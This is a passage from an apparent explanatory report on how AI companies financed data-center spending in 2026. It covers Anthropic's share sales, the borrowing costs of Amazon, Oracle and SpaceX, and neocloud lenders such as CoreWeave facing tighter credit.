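These alternatives make a firm limit on bonds less likely to stop the spending, and bond spreads a less complete measure of how easily AI companies can raise money. Anthropic, for example, raised $119.5 billion through its stock market listing and a private share sale less than two weeks before Amazon sold its convertible notes. The money makes Anthropic better able to pay for the computing it has agreed to buy from AWS, which removes one of the doubts about Amazon's contracts.

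### Were weaker borrowers hit harder?

Companies with lower credit ratings paid much more than Amazon to borrow. Around the start of August, SpaceX's 30-year bonds yielded 7.3% and Oracle's long bonds nearly 7.8%, according to *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026), a blog post and a weaker source than the financial press. Amazon's 30-year notes had a coupon of 6.100% in July. On $10 billion of debt, the difference between 6.1% and 7.8% costs $170 million a year.

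Oracle could still borrow despite its downgrade in July, and it was among the companies that raised money around the start of November. Five days after announcing its plans, Oracle used up in a single morning a borrowing cap meant to last four years, according to Goldman.

Smaller companies that rent out AI computing, often called neoclouds, had more trouble. Some shelved bond sales in early November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Reuters reporting. Bonds from CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, had already lost value. Banks also tightened their terms for AI infrastructure projects, even when a hyperscaler had guaranteed repayment. Hyperscalers are among the strongest borrowers, so lenders were probably worried about how much AI debt they already held, as well as about default.

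A shelved bond sale affects construction much more directly than a wider spread does. A neocloud without Amazon's cash flow or savings may have to delay a data center if it can't borrow. Some of its customers might then turn to AWS, so tighter credit for small companies could help Amazon in the short run.
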